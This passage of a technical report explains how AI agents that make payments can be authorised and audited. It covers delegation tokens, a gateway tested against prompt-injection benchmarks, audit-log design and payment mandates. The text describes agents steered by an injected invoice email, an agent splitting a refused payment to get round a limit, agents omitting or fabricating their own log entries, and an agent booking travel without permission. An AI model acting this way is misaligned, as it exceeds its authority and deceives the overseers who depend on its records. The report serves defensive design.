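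A transaction token is not a credential, so each agent still has to prove its identity. An attacker can replay a stolen token until it expires. Rejecting repeated identifiers, as with DPoP, may not work when several copies of a program share no memory, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues rely mainly on the token's short lifetime to limit replay.

An unmodified token identifies the program that requested it but not every agent that later handled it, which is its main weakness for attribution. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes replacing the token whenever a new agent takes over. The replacement would name the current and original agents, record the number of hops, and add the new agent to a list of programs that have requested a token. It could also record the lowest level of assurance (how far the company has checked an agent) anywhere in the chain, so that an unverified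 outside agent could not gain trust by passing its request through a well-checked internal one.

This reintroduces a call to the server at each hop. The main draft permits replacement tokens but warns that they may defeat the purpose of transaction tokens.

Raut's proposal also uses the "act" field differently from token exchange, where the outermost "act" entry is the current actor and changes at each hop. Raut keeps "act" fixed on the agent that received the original delegation and puts the current agent in a new field. In Dana's case, "act" would name the payment agent under token exchange and could name the orchestrator under Raut's proposal. An investigator who confused the two formats would blame the wrong agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, complains that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds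 of token, and the two uses of "act" are a good example.

Transaction tokens are valid only inside one trust domain, a group of systems that share security rules. The payment agent could not use one at the bank and would need the same cross-domain chaining as before.

The main draft is much closer to becoming a standard than the proposals for agents. By August 2026, the responsible IETF working group had reached consensus on it and planned to submit it to the steering group by December. The documents by Raut, McGuinness, and Prasad and colleagues are early proposals without that backing. They expire on 23 November, 1 November and 17 December 2026 respectively, unless their authors submit new versions. A company that uses these proposals' field names in its logs now may have to change them later.

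### Narrowing a token without a server

A capability token contains the permission itself, and whoever holds it can add restrictions without contacting anybody. The idea is much older than AI agents. Muruaga traces it from Dennis and Van Horn, who introduced capabilities, to Miller's formal account of attenuation and SPKI/SDSI, a scheme that allowed delegation over several hops.

One common design, called a macaroon, uses a function named HMAC. It turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Let $m$ be the original grant, $k$ the bank's secret key, and $c_i$ the restriction that the $i$-th holder adds:

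$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, m), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The bank gives Dana a grant $m$ to pay up to €20,000 per invoice, with the code $s_0$. Her software adds the restriction $c_1$, "at most €5,000", calculates a new code $s_1$, and gives the orchestrator $m$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, but not $s_0$. The orchestrator adds $c_2$, "only until 14:30", calculates $s_2$, and gives the payment agent $m$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$, but not $s_1$. The payment agent cannot remove $c_2$, because it would need $s_1$ to produce a matching code. The bank recalculates the codes, starting from its own key, and enforces the intersection directly by accepting the payment only if the final code matches and the payment satisfies every restriction.

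The bank learns what the restrictions are, but not which agent added them. To find that out, it needs a version in which each holder signs its own restriction with a private key. A signed version also works better between companies, because any service that trusts the issuer's public key can check the token, whereas checking an HMAC token requires the secret key.

Restrictions also have to be in terms that the final service can check. The bank does not have the company's supplier list, so it cannot enforce "supplier B only". It could limit payment to a specific account number, which would have stopped payment of the altered invoice if Dana's software had taken the number from the supplier file. If the orchestrator had copied the number from the email, the restriction would have allowed payment to the wrong account.

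To compare delays roughly, we assume that each call to a token server takes 20 milliseconds, and we leave out Dana's login and any calls needed to cross into the bank's systems.

| | New token at each hop | Transaction token | Capability token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the final service can verify | Principal, current agent, scope and expiry; earlier agents only on the server's word | Principal, fixed details and expiry; later agents only with an extension such as Raut's | Original grant and all restrictions; who added them only if holders sign |
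| Across a company border | Works if the other side trusts the server, or through chaining | Not valid; requires chaining | Works with public keys; with HMAC, only a holder of the secret key can check it |
| Server calls for Dana's two hops | 2 | 1, or 2 if the token names each agent | 0 |
| Added delay | 40 ms | 20 or 40 ms | Local calculation only |

A language model often takes seconds to choose its next step, so a delay of 40 milliseconds would hardly matter to Dana. A server failure matters more. If the server fails under token exchange, the agents cannot get new tokens and payments soon stop. Capability tokens let agents keep delegating without the server, but the company may not know which agents have received a copy, which makes it harder to withdraw authority down the chain. For payments, a new token at each hop is probably the better choice, because the server can refuse the request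 before each new agent acts.

### Testing limits outside the model

Muruaga's paper, published in August 2026, goes further than these token formats, and it reports tests. The system starts from an existing grant, such as one made under the authenticated delegation scheme of South and colleagues, which extends OAuth so that a service can check which user authorised which agent. Muruaga's system adds limits on what happens after that grant and does not replace OAuth.

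A gateway stands between the agents and their tools, and it stores the limits in a signed file that the language model cannot change. Before each tool call, the gateway makes six checks:

- The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
- The action is within the narrowed authority and the remaining budget, and does not form a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
- The request belongs to this task and to the current version of the rules.
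- If the action is risky enough, somebody has approved it with these exact details.
- The gateway can store evidence of the action.
- The action fits the task that the principal declared at the start.

If any check fails, the gateway refuses the call. It narrows authority by taking the intersection of permitted resources, actions and data types, as in the formula above. It takes the union of forbidden combinations, so an agent further down the chain inherits every prohibition from above and may receive new ones.

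Muruaga also proves that an agent's reach, which the paper calls its blast radius, can never exceed that of the agent that delegated to it. Each resource has a number between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and each session has a damage budget. If the budget is 1.0 and the orchestrator has used 0.4, the payment agent starts with 0.4 already used and has at most 0.6 left. Its permitted resources are also a subset of the orchestrator's, so its reach can equal the orchestrator's but not exceed it. The theorem compares an agent only with those above it, so it does not limit the combined use of two sub-agents working side by side unless they share one running total.

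In Muruaga's main security test, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The results therefore measure the gateway rather than the model's resistance to being tricked. This test used 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools. A second benchmark, InjecAgent, supplied 1,054 fixed cases.

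| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm in one action | 100% | 60.4% |

The zero success rates depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%. The rate for direct harm was high because those attacks needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take, so there was no combination to forbid.

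The gateway also gave the expected answer in all 99 tests of delegation chains two to eight hops long. This is useful evidence that the software does what Muruaga intended, but Muruaga wrote both the software and the expected answers. Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the system, and the gateway blocked 23. The other spread its actions over two sessions, which the gateway does not connect. All of the benchmarks were synthetic, and none of the results came from a company using the system.

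Agents completed fewer legitimate tasks with the protection in place. Over 949 AgentDojo pairs, their completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that required approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. In the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% even with approval.

The six checks together took a median of 0.05 milliseconds, and no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of runs. These figures come from a mostly idle laptop processor and exclude time spent on the model, the network, fetching rules from another machine and writing the evidence to storage. If a real gateway needed a 20-millisecond network trip, that would take 400 times as long as the median for all six checks.

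This gateway would probably not have stopped the altered invoice by itself. In the banking tests, the rule on combinations reduced the success rate of fraudulent transfers from 75% to zero. But Dana's agents have to read an outside email and then send money to pay an invoice, and Muruaga's design can lift the ban on combining these actions if the declared task explicitly includes both. The account number is a detail within a permitted action, and the paper leaves such details to other software. The approval check might have helped if the company had set it to cover all bank transfers and the person approving the payment had noticed that the account had changed.

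### What "pay invoices" leaves out

One objection to all of these designs is that the scope "pay invoices" leaves out almost everything Dana meant. She wanted the agents to pay genuine invoices, once each, for goods that had arrived, into the supplier's real account. Passing the scope faithfully through ten agents does not add these conditions.

Muruaga's results support the objection. In the AgentDojo test, 18 attacks succeeded despite the gateway. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, and most of these created calendar events. The gateway could determine that the task allowed the agent to write to the calendar, but not that a particular event came from the attacker. The other four attacks succeeded because the list of forbidden combinations was missing a pair.

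More detailed permissions help to some extent. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a grant have separate fields for details such as the amount and the payee. Dana cannot list every account number in advance, but her grant can require that the money go to the account in the company's supplier file, and that a person confirm any change to that file by calling the supplier on a known number. Software can check the first condition for each payment, and the second makes it harder for an attacker to change the file before a payment.

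The token will still leave out some of what Dana meant. No token can establish that a box of brake parts arrived undamaged, and somebody has to write each additional condition, which may then block a legitimate payment. The token is better treated as the outer limit of what Dana allowed than as a full description of what she wanted. The limit is also easier to prove in a dispute than what she wanted. If her grant limits payment to "the account on file" and the money went elsewhere, the company can show that the payment exceeded her authority without asking what she had in mind.

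## Recording each action so that the chain can be proved

A grant limited to "the account on file" helps Dana's company in a dispute only if the company can also prove where the €4,800 went, which agent sent it and for whom. To prove this, it needs an action record, the stored evidence of who did what, for whom, under which authority and when. Ordinary logs often don't provide all of this evidence. According to *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an early internet draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), such logs capture isolated events in single systems and do not consistently represent delegation.

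### The full record for one payment

Suppose the company now gives each agent its own identity, uses delegation tokens, and routes every tool call through a gateway. It still doesn't check account numbers, so it pays the altered invoice. The table shows what a full record of the payment could contain and which question would be unanswerable without each field.

| Field | Entry for the €4,800 payment | Question that depends on it |
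|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:12:07 | Was the authority still valid? |
| Task and step numbers | Task 2207, step 7, called from step 6 | Which email and which orders led to this payment? |
| Executor | Payment agent, copy 4, instructions version 12 | Which agent acted, and which copy should the operator stop? |
| Delegation chain | Dana, purchasing orchestrator, payment agent | For whom did it act? |
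| Authority | Grant 31: approved suppliers, up to €5,000 per invoice, until 14:30 | Had anybody permitted it? |
| Action and details | Transfer of €4,800 to supplier B, account ending 0417 | Where did the money go? |
| Sources of the details | Amount and account number: email of 14:10, read by the invoice agent in step 3 | What caused the error? |
| Checks | Rules version 5. Amount: passed. Supplier's name: passed | Did the software skip a rule? |
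| Approval | None required | Did a person approve this payment? |
| Result | Bank accepted it at 14:12:08, reference 77310 | Did the money leave, and which transfer should the bank recall? |
| Accountable owner | Finance director | Who must answer for it? |

Besanson's tuple already covers the executor, the chain, the authority and the checks. Surapani and colleagues would also log the original instruction, each tool's inputs and outputs, and links to the content that influenced the call. They expect the links to take the most resources to record and search.

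An investigator can sometimes fill a gap in the record from another system. If the chain is missing, for example, the grant number may help them find it in the authorisation server's log. Missing sources are much harder to recover, because somebody has to tag the account number with its source when the invoice agent reads the email.

It is easy to forget to record which version of the rules applied to an action. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed authorisation receipts, copies the policy reference at the time of the decision and never infers it from the current policy file. If Dana's company adds an account check on Thursday, an auditor who tests Tuesday's payment against Thursday's rules will wrongly find a violation, because the check was not required on Tuesday.

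Standards for such records are at an early stage. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets minimum contents for audit records. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. According to a summary by API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, the fields include the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the decision and an identifier that links related records.

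Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum fields cover the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. For Dana's payment, they would show that the payment agent, acting for Dana, requested a transfer at the bank and got permission. A correct payment to supplier B would produce the same entries, so the company has to add the amount and account number itself. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a common file format with mandatory fields, but the proposal is an individual submission, not a standard.

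### Why more logging cannot replace a missing field

Nian and colleagues prove a proposition about missing fields. Let $\pi$ be a rule that software can check, $F_\pi$ the fields needed to check it, and $S_\pi$ the steps whose records could supply those fields. Let $\hat F(s)$ be the fields about step $s$ that an auditor can recover from the log $\mathcal{L}$. Then:

$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is in } \hat F(s) \text{ for no } s \in S_\pi, \quad \text{then } \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

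The symbol $\bot$ means "undecidable", so the auditor cannot tell whether the agents kept or broke the rule. The auditor can decide the rule only if the union of the sets $\hat F(s)$ contains every field in $F_\pi$. If a field in $F_\pi$ is in none of the sets, it is not in their union, so the auditor cannot decide the rule, which completes the proof.

Checking whether a payment followed the rule "pay only into the account on file" requires knowing which account received the money and which account was on file at that moment. At 400 invoices a day, the company makes 100,000 payments in 250 working days. If its log has ten entries for each payment but omits the receiving account, the company cannot use those million entries to show that any payment followed the rule.

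Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, and it depends on how the company writes its rules. If the company combines two conditions into one rule, "at most €5,000, and into the account on file", a payment of €8,000 breaks that rule whichever account it goes to. An auditor could therefore decide the case even if the account number were missing from the log. If the conditions are separate rules, the auditor can see which one cannot be decided from the log.

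Zhao extends this from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "our agents paid only into accounts on file in October". Before anyone opens a log, the company and the auditor agree on which version of the rule applies, which actions and period the claim covers, which records will be used and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. One proven violation contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every payment. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

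A gap in the log is not itself a violation. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent sends an email under a policy that requires a prior grant, but the agent's log shows no grant. The server that issues grants lost its log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

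### Who writes the record

An agent, a gateway or the receiving service can each record the same payment, with different blind spots.

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent or the software that runs it | The email, the plan, messages between agents, failed attempts | Whatever it leaves out or misreports about itself | Anyone who controls the agent, including its operator |
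| A gateway between agent and tool | The exact call, the checks, refusals and approvals | Calls that go around it, and the origin of the details unless somebody has tagged them | Staff or intruders who control the gateway |
| The receiving service, here the bank | The request it received, the credential and the result | The email, the orchestrator's reasons, and attempts that the gateway blocked | The bank, or anyone who steals its signing key |

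Records from the agent are the richest but also the least reliable. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that when an attacker takes over an agent, the same code that misbehaves also writes the trace. Zhao cites a test in which Dai and colleagues made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. Cryptographic protection of that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. The test was small, but the result is unsurprising because a program can protect a false entry as well as a true one.

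A gateway is a better place to record authority, because it receives each call before the tool does. But a gateway in front of an email service has no record of what the agent read earlier, as in Muruaga's example of the leaked documents. A control at the orchestrator can connect the reading to the email, but a sub-agent that calls the email service directly bypasses it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using both controls.

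A request can also change after the gateway approves it but before it is sent. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026), a draft from the vendor Keel API, proposes keeping two records, one with a fingerprint of the request the gateway authorised and the other with a fingerprint of the request that was sent. If the fingerprints differ, an investigator knows that the request changed between those two points.

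Figuera proposes that the receiving service, here the bank, write the evidence. The bank signs a receipt containing an agent identifier, the type of action, fingerprints of the request and response, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt with a key from the agent's authorisation token, so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Neither the agent nor its operator has the bank's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt.

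Such a receipt would prove that the bank received the order for €4,800, but it would not help explain the order, because the bank never saw the email. Figuera also concedes that an agent leaves no receipts if it uses only services that don't issue them, that a service can collude with the operator, and that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts.

Evidence is much stronger when records written by separate systems agree. In another of Zhao's cases, a person approves sending a document at 10:02:11, the agent records sending it at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway records delivery at 10:02:15. The authorisation server, the agent and the mail gateway each keep their own record, and all three records contain the same recipient and document fingerprint.

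Dana's company can also compare the gateway's log with the bank's statement, and should look for payments missing from either one. A payment missing from the statement may have failed, but one missing from the log has gone around the gateway, which is probably more urgent.

### Linking records from agents that run at the same time

Suppose supplier B has two open invoices for €4,800 each, one genuine and one with altered bank details. Two copies of the invoice agent read them in the same second, and two copies of the payment agent pay them a moment later. If the logs record only times and amounts, nobody can tell which email led to which payment, and small clock errors make matching them even harder.

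A correlation identifier solves this by giving related records a common number:

1. When the altered invoice arrives, the gateway creates task number 2207.
2. Every call within the task gets its own step number and also carries the number of the step that called it.
3. Each agent passes the task number along with its order, and each log stores it.
4. The payment agent sends the number to the bank, which stores it next to its own payment reference.

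An investigator who starts from the bank's reference can then find step 7, follow the numbers back to the orchestrator's order, and list everything else that happened in task 2207. The result is Besanson's tree of calls. It resembles the traces engineers already use to follow one request through many servers, so a company may well have suitable software.

The gateway should create the number and check it on every call. If agents could choose their own numbers, a compromised agent could attach its payment to somebody else's task. Ordinary errors can break the link too. Surapani and colleagues warn that agents in the middle of a chain may discard or summarise the original task, and that an investigation fails if one of the logs has already expired.

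The tree still shows only calls, not where data came from, so the sources field must list every input, including those from other tasks. For example, if one email contains two invoices, a single reading step feeds two payments, which a tree with only one parent per step cannot show.

### Blocked attempts, retries and approvals

A log that contains only successful actions can make a suspicious sequence look normal. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the policy.

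The same thing could happen with Dana's €5,000 limit. An invoice for €9,600 arrives, the gateway refuses the payment, and the payment agent sends two transfers of €4,800. In a log that records only completed payments, the transfers look like payments for two ordinary invoices. If the gateway also records the refusal under the same task number, the attempt to get around the limit is obvious.

If the bank's reply gets lost, the payment agent may send the order again, and an investigator has to know whether the second order was a retry or a new payment. The company can give each intended payment one number and count the attempts separately. The bank can also use that number to refuse duplicates.

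Blank fields cause a similar problem with approvals. A blank could mean that the payment needed no approval, that it needed approval but nobody gave it, or that somebody approved it and the software failed to record the approval. The record above therefore says "none required". For longer stages of a task, Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly recording when each stage starts and ends, but they regard measuring unrecorded stages as an open problem.

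A record that a user clicked "confirm" is weak evidence of permission. In Zhao's case, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no grant for it. The firm's policy requires one, so the email violated the policy despite the apparent confirmation. The successor to Kasselman and colleagues' draft also states that local confirmations are not authorisation in themselves.

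The approval also has to cover the details that matter. If the payment agent asks "Pay supplier B €4,800?" and Dana agrees, she has approved a supplier and an amount but not the account ending 0417. Asking her to confirm every call separately would probably make her click without reading. Zhao allows one approval for a defined batch, as long as the record names the recipient and the exact documents, although the record still cannot show what the approver understood.

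### Hash chains and signatures

Anyone who can edit a log can change the account number in it after the payment. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a fingerprint of data, like those in DPoP, and changing even one digit produces a different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, links its records by calculating for each record $r_i$

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ i,\ r_i)$$

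where $H$ is the hash function, $i$ the record's sequence number and $h_{i-1}$ the hash of the previous record. Applied to the company's gateway, with signatures added, this would work as follows:

1. The gateway puts the record's fields in a fixed order, so that identical content always gives the same hash.
2. It adds the sequence number and the previous hash, calculates the new hash and stores it with the record.
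3. It signs the new hash with its private key.
4. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to an outside party, or to storage that nobody can overwrite.
5. An auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning, finds the first record that does not fit, checks the signatures, and compares the result with the outside copy.

If somebody changes the account in record 88,214, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 88,215. If they delete the record, the sequence has a gap. An intruder who controls the entire log and has the signing key could recalculate every later hash and sign the result again, and then only the outside copy would reveal the change. If the gateway sends its hash out on the hour, that intruder has until 15:00 to rewrite the 14:12 entry undetected. For payments, the company should send the hash far more often.

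Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it means for the payment's record |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of checking | An editor can change the account number unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage prevents deleting and reordering | The entry stays in place, but no hash ties it to the others |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before | A change breaks the links after it |
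| 3: signed | A digital signature covers entries or batches | An outsider can check the log without relying on the system that produced it |

The scale measures how well a log is protected against later changes, not who wrote its entries. An agent that signs its own log can reach level 3. The gateway that Nian and colleagues built also reaches level 3, but it records the agent that made a call much more reliably than the chain above that agent. A company could therefore have a perfectly protected log that does not lead to Dana.

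A signature proves only that the holder of a key signed an entry, not that the entry is true. If the invoice agent falsely writes "bank details unchanged" and signs it, the signature is still valid. Signing an old log also has limited value, because somebody may have altered it before it was signed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key signed something from proof that a person intended the result, and cryptography cannot prove intent.

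A signed chain also cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao demonstrates this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agents make two permitted payments and record both. In the second, they also make a third payment without permission and leave it out of the log. The log, its hashes, its signatures and any outside copy of them are identical in both histories. An auditor who has only this log must reach the same verdict in both, so a verdict of "all payments had permission" would be wrong in the second.

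Comparing an agent's log with an independent record can reveal activity that the log doesn't show. In Zhao's worked case, an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent could have sent the fourth by another route, the log could be missing an entry, or a person could have used the account. The auditor has to leave the question open until another record identifies the sender.

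### A drill with 200 known actions

A company can best test its records by tracing actions whose origin it already knows. In a hypothetical drill, staff send 200 payments through a test copy of the purchasing system. Each payment has a true chain of three links, from the payment agent back through the orchestrator to a person. Investigators try to reconstruct the chains from the records alone.

Nian and colleagues provide suitable measures. For action $s$, let $\rho(s)$ be the true chain, starting with the executor, and $\hat\rho(s)$ the longest unbroken part of it from the executor onwards that the investigators recover. For $N$ actions, attribution completeness (AC) is the share of chains they recover in full, and attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average number of links they recover:

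$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{\#\{s : |\hat\rho(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{ACD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s |\hat\rho(s)|$$

| Links recovered | Actions | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | Nothing |
| 2 | 30 | The token named a department and no person |
| 1 | 14 | The link to the orchestrator was missing or wrong |
| 0 | 6 | No record of the action existed |

Attribution completeness is 150/200, or 75%. The chain depth is (150 × 3 + 30 × 2 + 14 × 1) / 200 = 2.62 links out of three. The log contains 194 of the 200 actions, so the company could truthfully report that it records 97% of its agents' actions, even though it could not trace 25% of them to a person.

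The depth counts links only up to the first gap, so a record that names the payment agent and Dana but not the orchestrator between them counts as one link. The formulas also treat a wrong name like a missing one. If investigators named the wrong orchestrator in five of the 14 cases, the company might have stopped a healthy agent and left the faulty one running. A drill should therefore count wrong names separately from missing ones.

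Audit detection latency (ADL) is the time between a violation and the earliest moment at which an auditor could determine it from the record:

$$\mathrm{ADL} = t_{\text{detect}} - t_{\text{violate}}$$

Suppose 40 of the 200 payments went to accounts that were not on file. The company can determine this once its records include the receiving account number for each payment.

| How the account number reached the records | Violations | Latency |
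|---|---|---|
| The gateway recorded it | 20 | 2 seconds |
| The bank's log supplied it later | 12 | 30 minutes |
| Only the overnight statement contained it | 6 | 9 hours |
| It never did | 2 | Undefined |

Over the 38 violations with a defined latency, the median is 2 seconds and the mean is about 95 minutes. If the deadline for recalling a payment were ten minutes, only 20 of the 40 violations would be detectable in time, which neither average shows. The mean can also improve when records are lost. Without the overnight statement, six more latencies would be undefined and the mean would drop to about 11 minutes. A company that reports latency should therefore always report the number of undecidable cases with it. Latency also leaves out the time until somebody looks at the record.

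A second round could test damaged records. Zhao proposes deleting fields, whole entries or the independent log, re-signing what remains, and then checking whether auditors correctly answer "undecidable" instead of inventing a violation. Zhao has not run this test. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured a complete deployed system, and they give no guidance on what score is good enough. For a company that is just starting, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine suggests the much easier exercise of picking one consequential action that a real agent took last week and trying to explain it using only existing records.

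### Privacy and storage

The records take up little space. If each of the 400 daily invoices needs 12 tool calls and the record of each call takes 2 kilobytes, the company stores 9.6 megabytes a day, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. If it also stores the text that the model read before each call, at 200 kilobytes per call, the total rises to around 350 gigabytes a year. Most companies can still afford to store that much, but searching it quickly is harder, especially when investigators must follow links between thousands of documents.

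Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This saves space, but a company that judges risk by the type of action could easily discard records it later needs. For example, reading an email looks harmless, yet the email caused the misdirected payment. Keeping the sources of any detail that later ends up in a payment would be safer, even if the step that produced the detail carried little risk.

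The stored text also creates a privacy problem because it may contain bank details, personal messages and confidential contracts, which makes the log attractive to thieves. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection rules that require companies to collect as little data as possible, but they do not resolve the conflict. The company can avoid storing usable credentials by recording only a token's number or hash, so that a thief cannot use the log to make payments.

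Figuera's receipts contain hashes of requests and responses instead of the contents. Investigators who have the original order can use the hash to confirm that the bank received the same one, but they can't get the account number they need to recall the transfer from the hash alone. Hashes also protect short or predictable data poorly, because anyone with a list of likely account numbers can hash each one and look for a match, unless the company mixes in a secret value.

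*aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents and stores them separately from the decisions and hashes in the chain. When the retention period ends, the software erases the contents and records the erasure. The chain still passes its checks because it never included the encrypted contents directly. If Dana's company erased invoice emails after 90 days and supplier B complained after 120, the company could still prove that its gateway had allowed the payment and when, but it could no longer produce the altered email. The retention period therefore has to last at least as long as a supplier has to dispute a payment.

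## Linking a payment to an agent and a permission

Dana's company may keep a complete record of the €4,800 payment without having anything that its bank or supplier B can check for themselves. They receive a payment order with a credential attached, and most payment credentials are designed for a person to use. A card number or account login shows only that somebody had the number or password, and that could be the customer, an agent or a thief.

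### The 120,000 air miles

In Indicio's invented case of the 120,000 miles, the traveller, Sarah, lent her household assistant her login only so that it could watch fares and send her updates, according to Biometric Update. But the login also let the assistant spend her miles. The airline receives a correct login followed by a redemption, just as it would if Sarah had booked the trip herself.

If the airline had offered a second credential that gave access only to fares and balances, it could have refused the redemption without knowing who had requested it. A separate key for the assistant would not have shown whether Sarah or her husband Tom had given the order.

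In a similar case, Meta employees testing the company's Muse agent reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal chats that Reuters obtained. Meta called the problems described in the chats "isolated incidents".

Airlines disagree about how to handle AI agents. On 11 November 2026 United banned unauthorised outside agents from booking its flights, whether on its own site or through travel agencies. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes United's warning that shared logins may lead to unintended purchases or use of miles. The ban covers software that acts with full or partial autonomy, even if a person approves each step, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. Agents need United's written permission, and United was not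 yet working with any. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United's contract lets it cancel agents' bookings without notice, though it will honour those made before the ban.

Delta lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible for supervising them. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that Delta can identify agents when they approach, but added, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is" (Shaikh, *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*). He gave flight check-in as an example of what Delta would allow, whereas United uses it as an example of what an agent should not do, because passengers have to declare that their bags contain no explosives.

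Neither policy would show who spent Sarah's miles. United's terms bind the user, the agent's operator and the person the agent acts for, but an assistant that logs in through an ordinary browser with Sarah's password may look just like her. Delta's rule makes Sarah responsible for her agent, but applying it still requires finding out whether her agent or an intruder redeemed the miles.

### What the mandates contain

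A mandate states what an agent may buy or pay, and is signed so that other parties can check it. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to standardise mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the first version, which had separate intent, cart and payment mandates. Older explanations of AP2 still use those names, but version 0.2 has only checkout and payment mandates. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, which is now developing it.

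The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five parties:

- The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order.
- The merchant sells them.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a token for one payment.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the payment.
- The trusted surface is a screen on which the user reads and approves mandates. Ordinary software has to run it, without a language model.

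A closed mandate covers one finished order at a fixed price, while an open mandate sets limits for an order the agent has not yet assembled.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed order and its hash | The user, or the agent if the user is away | Merchant |
| Closed payment | Hash of the order, payee, amount, payment instrument | The user, or the agent if the user is away | Credential provider, payment processor and, where involved, the card network |
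| Open checkout | Acceptable merchants, items and quantities; the agent's public key | The user | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits such as amount, payees, instruments and dates; the agent's public key | The user | Credential provider, payment processor and, where involved, the card network |

AP2 has two trust models, which differ in whose key signs the user's approval. In one, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user has agreed on its screen, so the merchant has only the provider's word that anyone agreed.

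### A purchase with the user present

AP2's documentation uses a pair of gold sneakers for $199 as its example. With the user present, the purchase follows these steps, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and sends both to the trusted surface.
3. The user reads them and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both.
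4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the order it signed.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
7. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

A hash connects the two mandates. If $J$ is the merchant's signed order and $H$ the hash function, both contain

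$$h = H(J)$$

If someone raises the price to $299 after the user approved $199, the hash of the new order differs from $h$, and the merchant must reject the mandate. For the same reason, a thief who steals the payment mandate can't attach it to a different order.

### A purchase while the user is away

Here the user signs open mandates that set limits on the purchase, then leaves the agent to complete it. In the documentation's example, the open mandates allow one pair of the named sneakers from one merchant for at most $200. They expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key. The agent finds the sneakers at $199 and signs the closed mandates itself. It signs the payment mandate 13 seconds after the user's approval.

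Whoever checks the purchase now receives an open and a closed mandate. Let $O$ be the open mandate, $k$ the agent's key inside it, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ its limits, and $C$ the closed mandate. The checker accepts $C$ only if all of these conditions hold:

- The signature on $O$ comes from the user's credential or a trusted agent provider.
- The signature on $C$ matches $k$.
- $C$ contains the hash $H(O)$, so nobody can pair it with a different open mandate.
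- $C$ satisfies every limit $c_i$ and leaves unchanged any details that $O$ had already fixed.

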